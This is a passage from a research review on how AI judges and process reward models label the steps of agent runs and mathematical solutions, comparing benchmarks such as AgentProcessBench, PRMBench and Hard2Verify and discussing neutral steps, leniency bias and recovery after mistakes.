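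None of the five matched the 81.6% that the best judge reached on AgentProcessBench, although the runs differ too much for a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues report a single figure for all three labels together, so it doesn't show whether newer judges are less lenient or any better with neutral steps.

### Other places to draw the line

The neutral label is narrower in PRM800K than in AgentProcessBench, where a neutral step's correctness may be debatable. Lightman and colleagues required neutral steps in PRM800K to be correct, and they counted these steps as good when they scored whole solutions.

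Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, used the same PRM800K labels but took 0 to mean that a step is correct though suboptimal. Their model, PathFinder-PRM, first checks a step for mathematical errors and for inconsistencies, then judges whether it is both error-free and the best contribution to the solution. A neutral step passes the first two checks and fails the last, so its label counts against it here, although the same label counts in its favour in the other project.

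Checking for errors first improved PathFinder-PRM's overall score on PRMBench, a test of how well models find faults in mathematical steps. It scored 67.7, against 64.9 for a version that made all the predictions at once. But it was no better at spotting idle steps, scoring 58.9 against the other version's 62.1 on the part of the test about redundant and circular steps.

#### Matching a reference path

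Some benchmarks have no category for neutral steps. In Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, a step is correct only if the agent picks the same page element and the same type of operation as the human reference. In AMEX, a set of recorded phone tasks, a tap has to land inside the area the human touched. Everything else counts as unproductive, including harmless exploration and other valid routes to the goal.

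Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, considered this too strict and had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps more permissively. They counted a step as productive if it had the same intent as the reference action, made some progress in the right direction, or was reasonable and harmless exploration.

| Benchmark and agent | Correct by reference | Correct by GPT-5.4 | Changed from wrong to correct | Changed from correct to wrong |
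|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, GPT-4.1 | 18.1% | 27.6% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Mind2Web, GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 31.7% | 18.9% | 6.6% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-Next | 16.3% | 24.0% | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| AMEX, GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 84.0% | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| AMEX, GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | 87.5% | 18.9% | 0.2% |
| AMEX, Qwen3-Next | 58.9% | 75.1% | 17.0% | 0.8% |

The judge's labels agree with those from reference matching on 74% to 82% of steps, and most of the differences are steps that the judge changed from wrong to correct. On AMEX, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, the judge approved about 60% of the steps that reference matching had rejected. This could be positive-label bias or a fair correction of an overly strict rule. Zeng and colleagues point out that agreement alone is not enough to determine which labels are better. The changed labels also include both exploratory steps and alternative routes, so we can't tell from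 them how many exploratory steps the judge approved.

On Mind2Web, the judge also rejected between 34% and 38% of the steps that matched the reference. Some of these rejections may be right, since a step counts as a match if the element and the type of operation agree, even if the agent typed the wrong text. Still, the judge was not simply lenient, because it rejected this many matching steps even under permissive instructions.

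The effect is larger on Mind2Web-Live, where agents use the real web and pass checkpoints on the way to the goal. If only steps that reach a checkpoint count as correct, the share of correct steps is 13.7%. Counting every step up to the last checkpoint reached raises the share to between 26% and 30%, and GPT-5.4's permissive labels raise it to between 59% and 70%. A judge that approves every step could therefore be 14% or 70% accurate on these tasks, depending on the definition.

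The definition also changes how overconfident a judge appears. Zeng and colleagues tested critics that estimate, before an action runs, the probability that it will advance the task. One critic reasoned step by step before estimating. When the permissive labels replaced the rule-based ones, its calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and the actual share of productive steps) fell in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. With GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, it fell from 0.459 to 0.335. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from rules that count exploration as failure. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the permissive labels, and any leniency it shares with the critics would also lower the measured error.

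Unlike AgentProcessBench, their own method uses hindsight. After each run, a model reads the whole record and marks every step as productive or unproductive. When the critic assesses a new action, it receives similar past steps with these labels. The hindsight labels improved calibration 95% as much as reference labels did on Mind2Web, and 61% as much on AMEX.

With full hindsight, the labeller no longer has to guess what a step led to, but it may mark a sensible step as a mistake because the result was unlucky. The labelling prompt counts a step as unproductive if the agent then had to retry or change its approach, so opening a page that times out counts as a mistake. So does an exploratory step that shows the agent it is on the wrong track.

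#### Separate questions for each step

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the single label into several questions. The benchmark has 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, divided into 2,814 subgoals. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. A missing file or a system failure makes a subgoal infeasible, so outside failures no longer share a label with idle steps.

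The guidelines also say that verification usually does not count as progress, but it can if it reveals that the previous approach was wrong or changes what the agent should do next. Rechecking something the agent has already confirmed never counts. About 60% of steps made progress. The rest include misclicks as well as idle checks and blocked attempts, so a "no" on progress does not show whether a step was neutral or wrong.

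The next table compares judges with human reviewers who labelled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so the rarer answer has equal weight. Each question counts only where the judge answered the previous one correctly.

| Judge and reasoning effort | Subgoal | Feasibility | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
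| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, maximum | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

At maximum effort, GPT-5.6-Sol is nearly as good as people at telling what the agent was trying to do and whether it finished. It is far worse at judging feasibility and progress, the two questions that matter most for neutral steps. When it is wrong about feasibility, it mostly judges an infeasible subgoal to be feasible. People judged the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort.

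Wang and colleagues suspect that the questions about feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other two. A menu option may seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu. An edit that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug could reasonably count as progress or not. Human reviewers also agreed less on these two questions, but their kappa was still 0.847 for feasibility and 0.869 for progress.

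These results give further reason to doubt that delay fully explains the mistakes on AgentProcessBench. The judges here saw the complete run, and their prompt did not forbid hindsight, yet they still did poorly on progress. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the annotators had detailed rules for what counts as progress, while the judges' prompt only asked whether the agent was progressing towards the subgoal. The sample answer in that prompt also marked every step as feasible and as making progress, which may have encouraged the judges to do the same.

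### Scoring a step by the progress it makes

One can also drop the three labels and score a step by how much it changes the probability of success. Suppose an agent has to send a customer the signed version of a contract, but can't tell from the file names which of two files is the right one. It has two tool calls left and needs one to send a file. Unless it learns more, it will pick a file at random, so its chance of success is 0.5. It uses the spare call to open one of the files.

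If the call times out, the agent has learned nothing and can still send a file at random. Its chance of sending the right file stays at 0.5, so the step is worth 0. If the file opens and turns out to be an unsigned draft, the other file must be the right one. The chance rises to 1, and the step is worth +0.5. If the agent repeats the call after a timeout and it times out again, no calls are left to send a file. The chance drops from 0.5 to 0, and the repeated step is worth −0.5.

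Opening the wrong file was as useful as opening the right one, which would also have raised the chance of a correct guess to 1. A judge that only checks whether the agent found the contract would miss this. Ruling out a file helps less when there are more files left to check. With 100 files, it would raise the chance of a correct guess only from 1% to about 1.01%. On this view, neutral and useful steps differ in degree.

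The score also depends on the agent. Suppose a more careful agent always opens a file first if it has a call to spare, and 20% of calls to open a file time out. Its chance of success at the start is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Step | Label under AgentProcessBench's definitions | Change for the agent that would guess | Change for the careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a file times out | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
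| The opened file is the wrong one | +1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| The agent repeats the failed call, which fails again | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both agents made the same sensible call, but the timeout lowers the careful agent's score by 0.4 and doesn't change the other's. A score based on what happened after the call includes luck, which the neutral label for outside failures is meant to exclude.

One way to leave out luck is to value the decision before its result is known. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, do this with two quantities from reinforcement learning. The promise of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the expected probability of success after taking action *a* in state *s*. The value of the state, *V*(*s*), is the average promise of the actions that the agent might take there. Progress is the difference:

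*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

For the agent that would otherwise guess, opening a file has a promise of 0.9 and the state has a value of 0.5, so the decision is worth +0.4 whether or not the call then times out. For the careful agent, the decision is worth 0 because that agent always opens a file.

Xi and colleagues argue that actions in agent tasks are often not clearly right or wrong, since an agent that clicks the wrong link can go back. They train their model on progress as well as promise because they expect promise alone to discourage exploration. In their example, an agent has to leave the page where a comment belongs and log in before it can post the comment.

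To calculate progress from a recorded run, they assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the only reward comes at the end, the value of the current state then equals the promise of the previous action, and progress becomes the difference between two successive promises:

*A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).

Random timeouts break this assumption. When the careful agent's call times out, its next step is to send a file at random. The call had a promise of 0.9 and the sending step has a promise of 0.5, so the formula gives the sending step −0.4, even though the timeout caused the drop and sending a file was the best move left.

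This matters less in the environments Xi and colleagues used, a simulated web shop (WebShop) and two games (BabyAI and TextCraft). They tested their model in a search that kept the eight best partial runs at each stage. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 76.0 on WebShop and 56.7 on TextCraft, against 54.5 and 44.3 for a model that rated only promise. On BabyAI, the two were almost equal. These scores measure how well the agent did its tasks, so they are evidence that progress helps guide a search, but not that it picks out the same neutral steps as people do.

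*Rewarding Progress* (2024) applies the same idea to language-model reasoning, but it measures the probability of success with a separate model, called the prover, instead of the model that wrote the step. The choice of prover affects which steps look neutral. A prover that always recovers from mistakes, or one that never solves the problem, would give every step a score of 0 because no step would change its probability of success. With suitable provers, search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by an ORM, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

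## Labelled mathematical solutions: the same bias, and its exceptions

Mathematical solutions are in some ways a simpler test for a judge than agent runs, because no tool times out, no customer changes a request, and a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever comes after it. Judges still approve too many steps. On PRMBench, a set of solutions with planted errors, 20 of 25 judges missed more than half of the wrong steps, and 22 of 29 did so on the olympiad proofs of Hard2Verify. But a few PRMs reject a large share of correct steps, and the best judges of olympiad proofs catch nearly four in five mistakes.

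### Errors planted in correct solutions

For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition, or a theorem used where it does not apply. The resulting 6,216 solutions have 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, so about 84% of steps are correct.

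They tested 14 PRMs and 11 prompted language models, all from early 2025 or before. In their full results, 24 of the 25 judges have a higher TPR than TNR. The first three rows of the table below show some of these judges. The other three rows come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which compared more recent PRMs on the same benchmark. The last two columns are estimates calculated from TPR and TNR with the signal-detection formulas in the first section.

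| Judge on PRMBench | TPR | TNR | Sensitivity *d′* | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.7 | −0.3 |

GPT-4o catches almost twice as many wrong steps as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but the two separate right steps from wrong ones about equally well. GPT-4o catches more almost entirely because it has a lower threshold for flagging a step, so it also flags 17% of the correct steps, against about 5% for the PRM. Its plain accuracy is 79%, lower than the 84% a judge would get by approving every step.

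In principle, the labels should be reliable, because planting an error makes its location certain. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so some labels may still be wrong. Pandit and colleagues also object that errors inserted by a model may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

One of the altered solutions that Song and colleagues print shows both problems. The task is to compute (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), and the solution correctly reduces this to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour that uses the formula for a sum of sines, although the solution needs a product. The altered solution then states that the detour doesn't help, still gives the right answer of 1/8, and ends with a comment few solvers would write, that the mistake did not change the result.

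The labels mark all eight steps from the start of the detour to the answer as wrong. Math-Shepherd-7B, an older PRM, passed seven of them and ReasonEval-7B passed five. Yet the first four steps contain no false calculation, and they apply a correct formula correctly. The first real mistake is simplifying 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8) to 2 × 1 × √2/2. Someone using AgentProcessBench's three labels might well call the earlier steps neutral, so a judge that passes them isn't clearly too lenient.

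### Judges that reject too much

GenPRM-7B is an exception, in Agrawal and colleagues' own table, to their claim that existing PRMs consistently label too many steps correct. It catches about three quarters of the wrong steps but also rejects nearly half of the correct ones. Because correct steps are so common on PRMBench, only about 22% of the steps it flags are wrong. Math-Shepherd-7B is also slightly harsh, accepting 51.5% of correct steps (TPR) and catching 61.1% of wrong ones (TNR), though it does not do much better than chance.

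Song and colleagues report contradictory results for a third PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B. Their discussion of bias gives it a TPR of 30.1% and a TNR of 79.7%, which would make it the harshest judge they tested, but their full results give 88.5% and 42.7%. A different cut-off alone would not explain the gap, because the estimated *d′* also changes, from about 0.3 for the first pair to 1.0 for the second. Some of their breakdowns by error type fit the first pair and others fit the second, so the paper may mix two separate runs.

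Skywork-PRM-7B looks harsh on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked only the first error. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that the model accepted 83% of the correct solutions to primary-school problems but only 32% of those to olympiad problems from OlympiadBench.

Part of this is due to the way ProcessBench counts. A judge accepts a solution only if it flags none of the steps, so false alarms add up. A PRM that passes 88.5% of correct steps would accept just 29% of correct ten-step solutions if its false alarms were independent. Pandit and colleagues saw the same effect with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on olympiad proofs. By step, its TPR was 89.5% and its TNR 22.1%. By whole solution, the rates were 55.6% and 78.1%, so the same verdicts look lenient in one count and fairly harsh in the other. (The percentages suggest that the second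 count included only 18 fully correct solutions.)

Unfamiliar material can also reverse the direction of a PRM's errors. Pisano and Navigli trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd dataset, which labels a step by how often a model can still reach the right answer from there. On OlympiadBench, this PRM accepted 96% of the correct solutions and found the first error in only 7% of the faulty ones. They then gave it planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks, with the steps written in stilted, template-based English. It accepted fewer than 2% of the correct solutions. Another PRM, trained on PRM800K, accepted all the correct plans but found the first error in fewer than 1% of the faulty ones. It would be hard to predict from a PRM's results in mathematics whether it will reject correct solutions or miss errors elsewhere.

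### Redundant and circular steps

PRMBench has two categories that resemble the neutral steps of agent runs. A redundant step is one that can be deleted without affecting the solution's correctness. Circular reasoning is a special case of redundancy in which the solution returns to an earlier step after going through several others. The benchmark labels the unnecessary steps in both categories as wrong.

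Redundant lines in a finished proof are only partly comparable to an agent's exploratory steps, because the lines were never needed, whereas an agent may have to open a folder to learn that it is empty.

Song and colleagues score judges by PRMScore, the average of the F1 scores for correct and for wrong steps. They put random guessing at 50, the score a judge gets by flagging the right number of steps at random. The 14 PRMs average 50.5 on redundant steps and 52.9 on circular ones, compared with 61.5 on factual errors. Human volunteers scored 80.2 on redundant steps and 81.7 on circular ones, so people can usually see which steps are unnecessary.

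| Judge | Redundant steps flagged | Circular steps flagged | Factual errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 22.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 16.3% | 43.3% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 1.2% | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 13.6% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (on a small sample) | 53.3% | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has the highest overall score of any PRM here. It flags half of the factual errors and almost none of the redundant steps. A PRM trained on correctness labels learns little that would lead it to flag a correct but useless step, so missing redundant steps does not necessarily show extreme leniency. Song and colleagues note that the neutral label in PRM training data often corresponds to redundant steps, and suggest training on fewer such steps.

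GPT-4o has the opposite problem of flagging too many steps as redundant. It flags 70% of the redundant steps, but also a third of the other steps in the same solutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking flags only 47% of the redundant steps, but does better overall because it flags only 9% of the others.

How developers treat neutral labels in training may affect how lenient a PRM becomes. One PRM that Pisano and Navigli examined was trained on PRM800K with neutral steps counted as correct. They trained the same base model on the same data but kept the three labels as graded scores. On OlympiadBench, the new version found the first error in 48.4% of faulty solutions, up from 35.7%, but accepted 56.0% of correct solutions, down from 87.3%. They also switched from sorting steps into two classes to predicting a number, so the neutral labels may not be the only cause. Most of the change looks like a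 stricter threshold, since the gain in errors found is smaller than the loss in correct solutions accepted.

### Natural errors in olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify uses models' own errors instead of planted ones. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and 58% of the steps are correct. Only 42 solutions are correct throughout, including four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 attempts.

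Labelling took over 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took about 90 minutes to grade, and three rounds of review followed. PRMBench has about 45 times as many step labels, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to study natural errors.

The annotators were strict. Besides applying error propagation, they marked a step wrong if it made an unjustified leap, left out a case, or cited a theorem whose conditions were not met. These rules suit competition proofs, where a true statement without a proper argument earns little credit.

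| Judge on Hard2Verify | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | *d′* (estimate) | *c* (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| o3 | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0% | 27.6% | 42.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
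| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

TNR falls towards 0 down the table, while TPR rises slowly towards 1. The weakest judges approve nearly everything. They discriminate less well than GPT-5, but that alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because a judge that can't follow a proof could just as easily reject it or guess. The criterion also rises, so these judges mostly approve when uncertain.

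Pandit and colleagues note that the judges' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a judge may need some of that ability to find mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B's scores for naming the first error fit this suggestion. Its balanced F1 is 58.0 on ProcessBench, which has easier problems, and 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it found the right step in only two of the 158 faulty solutions. However, the two sets use different annotation rules, so harder problems may not account for the whole drop.

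A typical miss involves a proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a problem on the 2023 IMO shortlist. The proof establishes an equation between polynomials at only one point, but treats it as if it held everywhere and concludes that their coefficients match. The polynomials *x*² and 2*x*, for example, are equal at *x* = 2 but have different coefficients. The annotators marked the step wrong, but the judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it without mentioning the gap. In another proof, the same judge accepted an argument by cases that omitted one case.

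Some of these misses may come from differences in the instructions. The annotators' guidelines explain at length that a step needs adequate justification. The judges' prompt asks only whether a step is correct, whether it is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it rests on an earlier error, so a judge could follow it and still accept a true claim with a weak argument. But GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps with the same prompt, so the wording can't be the main reason that GPT-4.1 caught only 14%.

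Judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the proof. The three models that wrote the proofs also served as judges, and each caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors are probably just harder to see, and its low TNR on its own proofs is weak evidence of self-favouritism. Better evidence is that Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

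### Later judges on competition proofs

The best score on Hard2Verify did not clearly rise after a year of new models. Wang, Singh and colleagues (*Reasoning Jury*, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5. They then used a longer prompt of their own, under which the judge lists specific defects and rates how serious each one is.

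| Judge, with the longer prompt | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps and, by calculation, passed about 90% of the correct ones, so it is still lenient, though far less than Claude Sonnet 4 was. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably partly because of the prompt. Judges were told to leave out any objection that was not specific enough, which discourages them from flagging steps. Wang and colleagues compared the two prompts only with GPT-5.4, so the effect on the other models is unknown. The comparison also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

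A judge can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests models as judges of whole proofs written by other models, using experts' records of the errors. The stricter of its two scoring methods requires a judge to match the experts on the reason and location of the error as well as the verdict. Average TNR was 12.3 points lower under this method. The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a balanced F1 of 65.1, and judges had more trouble rejecting invalid proofs than accepting valid ones. Hard2Verify checks only the labels, so rejections made for the wrong reason may inflate its TNRs too.

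### Checking a proof in pieces

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) changed what the judge reads. Software can check proofs in formal languages such as Lean because every claim is precise and each part states what it assumes. Translating a research proof into Lean can take months, so they kept the proofs in ordinary language and borrowed only the structure of formal proofs.

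Their method has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them.
2. The model checks each module separately, taking for granted the other results that the module uses.
3. A further call to the model sorts the objections and assigns them to steps of the original proof.
4. The whole procedure runs several times, and a step counts as wrong if any run flags it.

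In a proof for problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, an early result shows that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma wrongly takes this to mean that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof the two statements may be pages apart, but the module puts the earlier result directly beside the lemma that misuses it, and the judge caught the error.

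With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, Barkallah and colleagues found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. Direct judging with eight runs found about as many, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Under their rule, another run can add flags but never remove them, so repetition makes any judge stricter. Since both methods reached about 90%, a small model can notice most of these errors at least once in eight attempts. The translation helps reduce the false alarms that this strictness brings. Judging the translated proof in a single call, without the separate checks, also beat direct judging.

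Errors in research papers were much harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues gathered 100 papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors, though the new method found more than direct judging did and raised fewer objections that matched no corrected error. Some of those objections may be right, because a paper can contain errors that its authors never disclosed.

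A more exact test used 16 proofs that AI systems had written for unpublished research problems. Expert referees had identified 24 errors in them, and a judge had to give the right reason for each. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the new method and 54% with direct judging, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of its objections were right with either method. Further runs raised the new method's figure to 71% but barely changed the figure for direct judging. GPT-5.5 therefore probably could not recognise the remaining errors in the form that direct judging presented them, and a lower threshold for objecting would not have helped much.

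## Is tool use harder to verify than mathematical derivation?

Fan and colleagues argue that open-ended tool use is fundamentally harder to evaluate than a mathematical derivation. They base this on AgentProcessBench, where judges give too many positive labels and have trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones. The excess of positive labels is weak support, since judges of mathematical solutions show the same bias. But Fan and colleagues also argue that mathematical failures typically come from faulty logic or arithmetic, while an agent can also fail because it misreads a changing environment, misunderstands a request or breaks a policy, and it may do damage that it can't undo.

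### Reasons to expect a difference

A judge sees only the record of a run, not the environment. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to remove someone from a list of contacts. It enters the person's phone number where the tool expects an internal identifier. Both are strings of text, so the call looks fine, and the only way to find out that no such identifier exists is to check the contact list. In a derivation, by contrast, everything a judge needs to check a line is usually on the page or in a textbook.

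Feedback from the environment also helps the judge, though. In this example, the tool rejects the call and the record shows the rejection. Mathematical reasoning has no such external feedback, as Xi and colleagues note, so a false line of algebra produces no error message. Judging an agent's step is harder than judging a line of a derivation mainly when the environment accepts a wrong call without returning an error.

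Users' requests can be ambiguous, whereas a competition math problem normally has only one intended reading. If someone asks an agent to cancel "the meeting with Anna" and the calendar has two, the record may not show which one the user meant. AgentProcessBench prompts judges to give +1 to a step that carries out a specific instruction from the user, even if it departs from the overall goal, so judges have to decide what the user specifically asked for.

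A sensible action can be wrong if it breaks a policy. Changing a delivery address when a customer asks is helpful, but it is an error if the agent skips an identity check that the shop requires. A judge therefore has to check each step against a possibly long set of rules. Mathematical steps need a similar check, because a theorem holds only under certain conditions. Pandit and colleagues discuss a proof in which a judge accepted a use of Weyl's equidistribution theorem that the annotators found insufficiently justified.

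A task may have several valid solutions. The agent in the contact example could have looked up the identifier first and finished in two calls. A judge that knows only one reference solution might reject another that works just as well. This problem hardly distinguishes tool use from mathematics, though, because a theorem can also have many proofs.

Some actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to the wrong person or deleting an essential file. This makes a missed error more harmful, but the error isn't necessarily harder to spot, since a wrong address is just as visible in a sent email as in a draft. The judge's task is harder if it has to approve the action in advance, because it can't use the result as evidence.

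Finally, the value of a step can depend on what follows, which is part of why neutral steps are hard to judge. The problem is milder in mathematics, where the usefulness of a correct line also depends on the rest of the proof.

### Errors that persist and errors that get repaired

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe the usual view of a derivation formally. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if the first *t* steps of a solution contain an error, and 0 if they don't. Then

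*y*ₜ₊₁ ≥ *y*ₜ,

because adding a line to a flawed argument doesn't remove the flaw. The whole solution is flawed if any step is, so it is only as strong as its weakest link. Jia and colleagues label the solution up to each point, and not the single steps, because after an error it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct by itself. On this view, a judge only has to find the first error. Everything before it is sound, and every longer part of the solution is flawed.

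Agent runs differ from mathematical derivations because a later step can make up for an invalid one. In the contact example, the agent's second call finds the identifier and its third removes the contact. Rezaeian and colleagues write the validity of the three calls as (0, 1, 1). They multiply these values to get the validity of the run up to each call, which is (0, 0, 0) even though the task succeeded.

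The sequence (0, 0, 0) follows the same rule as a derivation, since a label can never return to 1 after a 0. Errors therefore persist partly by definition, because each label covers all the steps so far instead of only the latest one. Agent steps can be labeled this way too. But an early error predicts failure better for a solver that never goes back, because it usually ruins the solution. An agent may still complete its task after an early mistake.

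How often agents recover varies widely. Rezaeian and colleagues ran Llama-4 Maverick on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. When the agent followed an unverified plan, 190 runs contained an invalid call, and 138 of those still succeeded. When it alternated between reasoning and acting without such a plan, 126 runs contained an invalid call, and only about 1% of those succeeded. The only errors counted here are calls that can't be executed, which may leave the environment unchanged, as in the contact example. Removing the wrong contact would be a valid call and might be much harder to repair.

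Fan and colleagues draw the opposite contrast, describing mathematical errors as often repairable through backtracking and tool errors as often permanent. The two contrasts are compatible because they concern different things. A solver who is free to backtrack can cross out a false line without lasting effects. An agent can also abandon a false belief, but it can't take back an email it sent because of that belief.

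Models that write long chains of reasoning do backtrack, which causes trouble for judges of mathematics too. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solver made a mistake and later corrected it. The table gives each PRM's accuracy in judging whether the solutions were correct.

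| PRM | No mistakes | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 79% | 27% |

Some of the drop may reflect accurate scoring of single steps, because a PRM that detects the real mistake and then keeps its score low would misjudge the solution in this test. Still, recovery is clearly a problem outside tool use too.

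Yang and colleagues also tested the PRMs on individual steps from 800 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 97% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it passed were wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B passed only 35% of the correct steps. Some PRMs are therefore too lenient when solutions include backtracking, while others are much too harsh.

Jia and colleagues suggest a way to judge solutions that contain backtracking. They treat the solution as a graph in which each claim is linked to the claims it follows from. Claims that the solver retracts are removed from the graph, and the judge assesses only what is left. A step improves the solution if it lowers the estimated probability of an error, damages it if it raises that probability, and is neutral if the probability stays about the same.

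The proposal is conceptual, and its neutral category would be very broad. A correct step that completes a proof leaves the probability of an error roughly unchanged, as an idle remark does, so both would be labeled neutral. For an agent, the graph would also have to include the effects of its actions, which remain when the agent changes course.

### How to label the steps after a mistake

If agents can recover, someone has to decide how to label the steps between a mistake and its repair. Suppose a user asks an agent to order three monitors if they cost less than £500 in total:

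1. The agent opens the product page, which gives a price of £210, and notes it down as £120.
2. It calculates that three monitors cost £360.
3. It places the order.
4. It reads the confirmation, which gives a total of £630, cancels the order and tells the user that the monitors are too expensive.

| Step | Label with error propagation | Label for the step alone | Does the run so far contain an error? | Would the tools accept the calls? |
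|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misreads the price | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Calculates the total | Wrong | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Places the order | Wrong | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Cancels and explains | Correct | Correct | Yes | Yes |

A judge that assessed each step alone would match only two of the four labels under error propagation. Both mismatches would look like positive-label bias, even though the judge had interpreted the run correctly. AgentProcessBench's prompt explains the rule, but some of the leniency that the benchmark measures could still come from judges applying it inconsistently. FirstErrAcc largely avoids this problem, because the first wrong step is the same with or without error propagation.

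Other researchers use rules that suit different purposes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels correctness locally and counts a run as recovered only if it solves the task, even if the agent returns to correct steps. The monitor run would count as recovered because the agent ended up doing what the user wanted. The paper's analysis of first mistakes leaves out runs that fail without a single decisive mistake.

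*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looks for the one critical error in a failed run, without which the run could have succeeded. If the shop had refused to cancel the order, the critical error would be the misread price. Since the shop cancelled the order and the run succeeded, there is no critical error.

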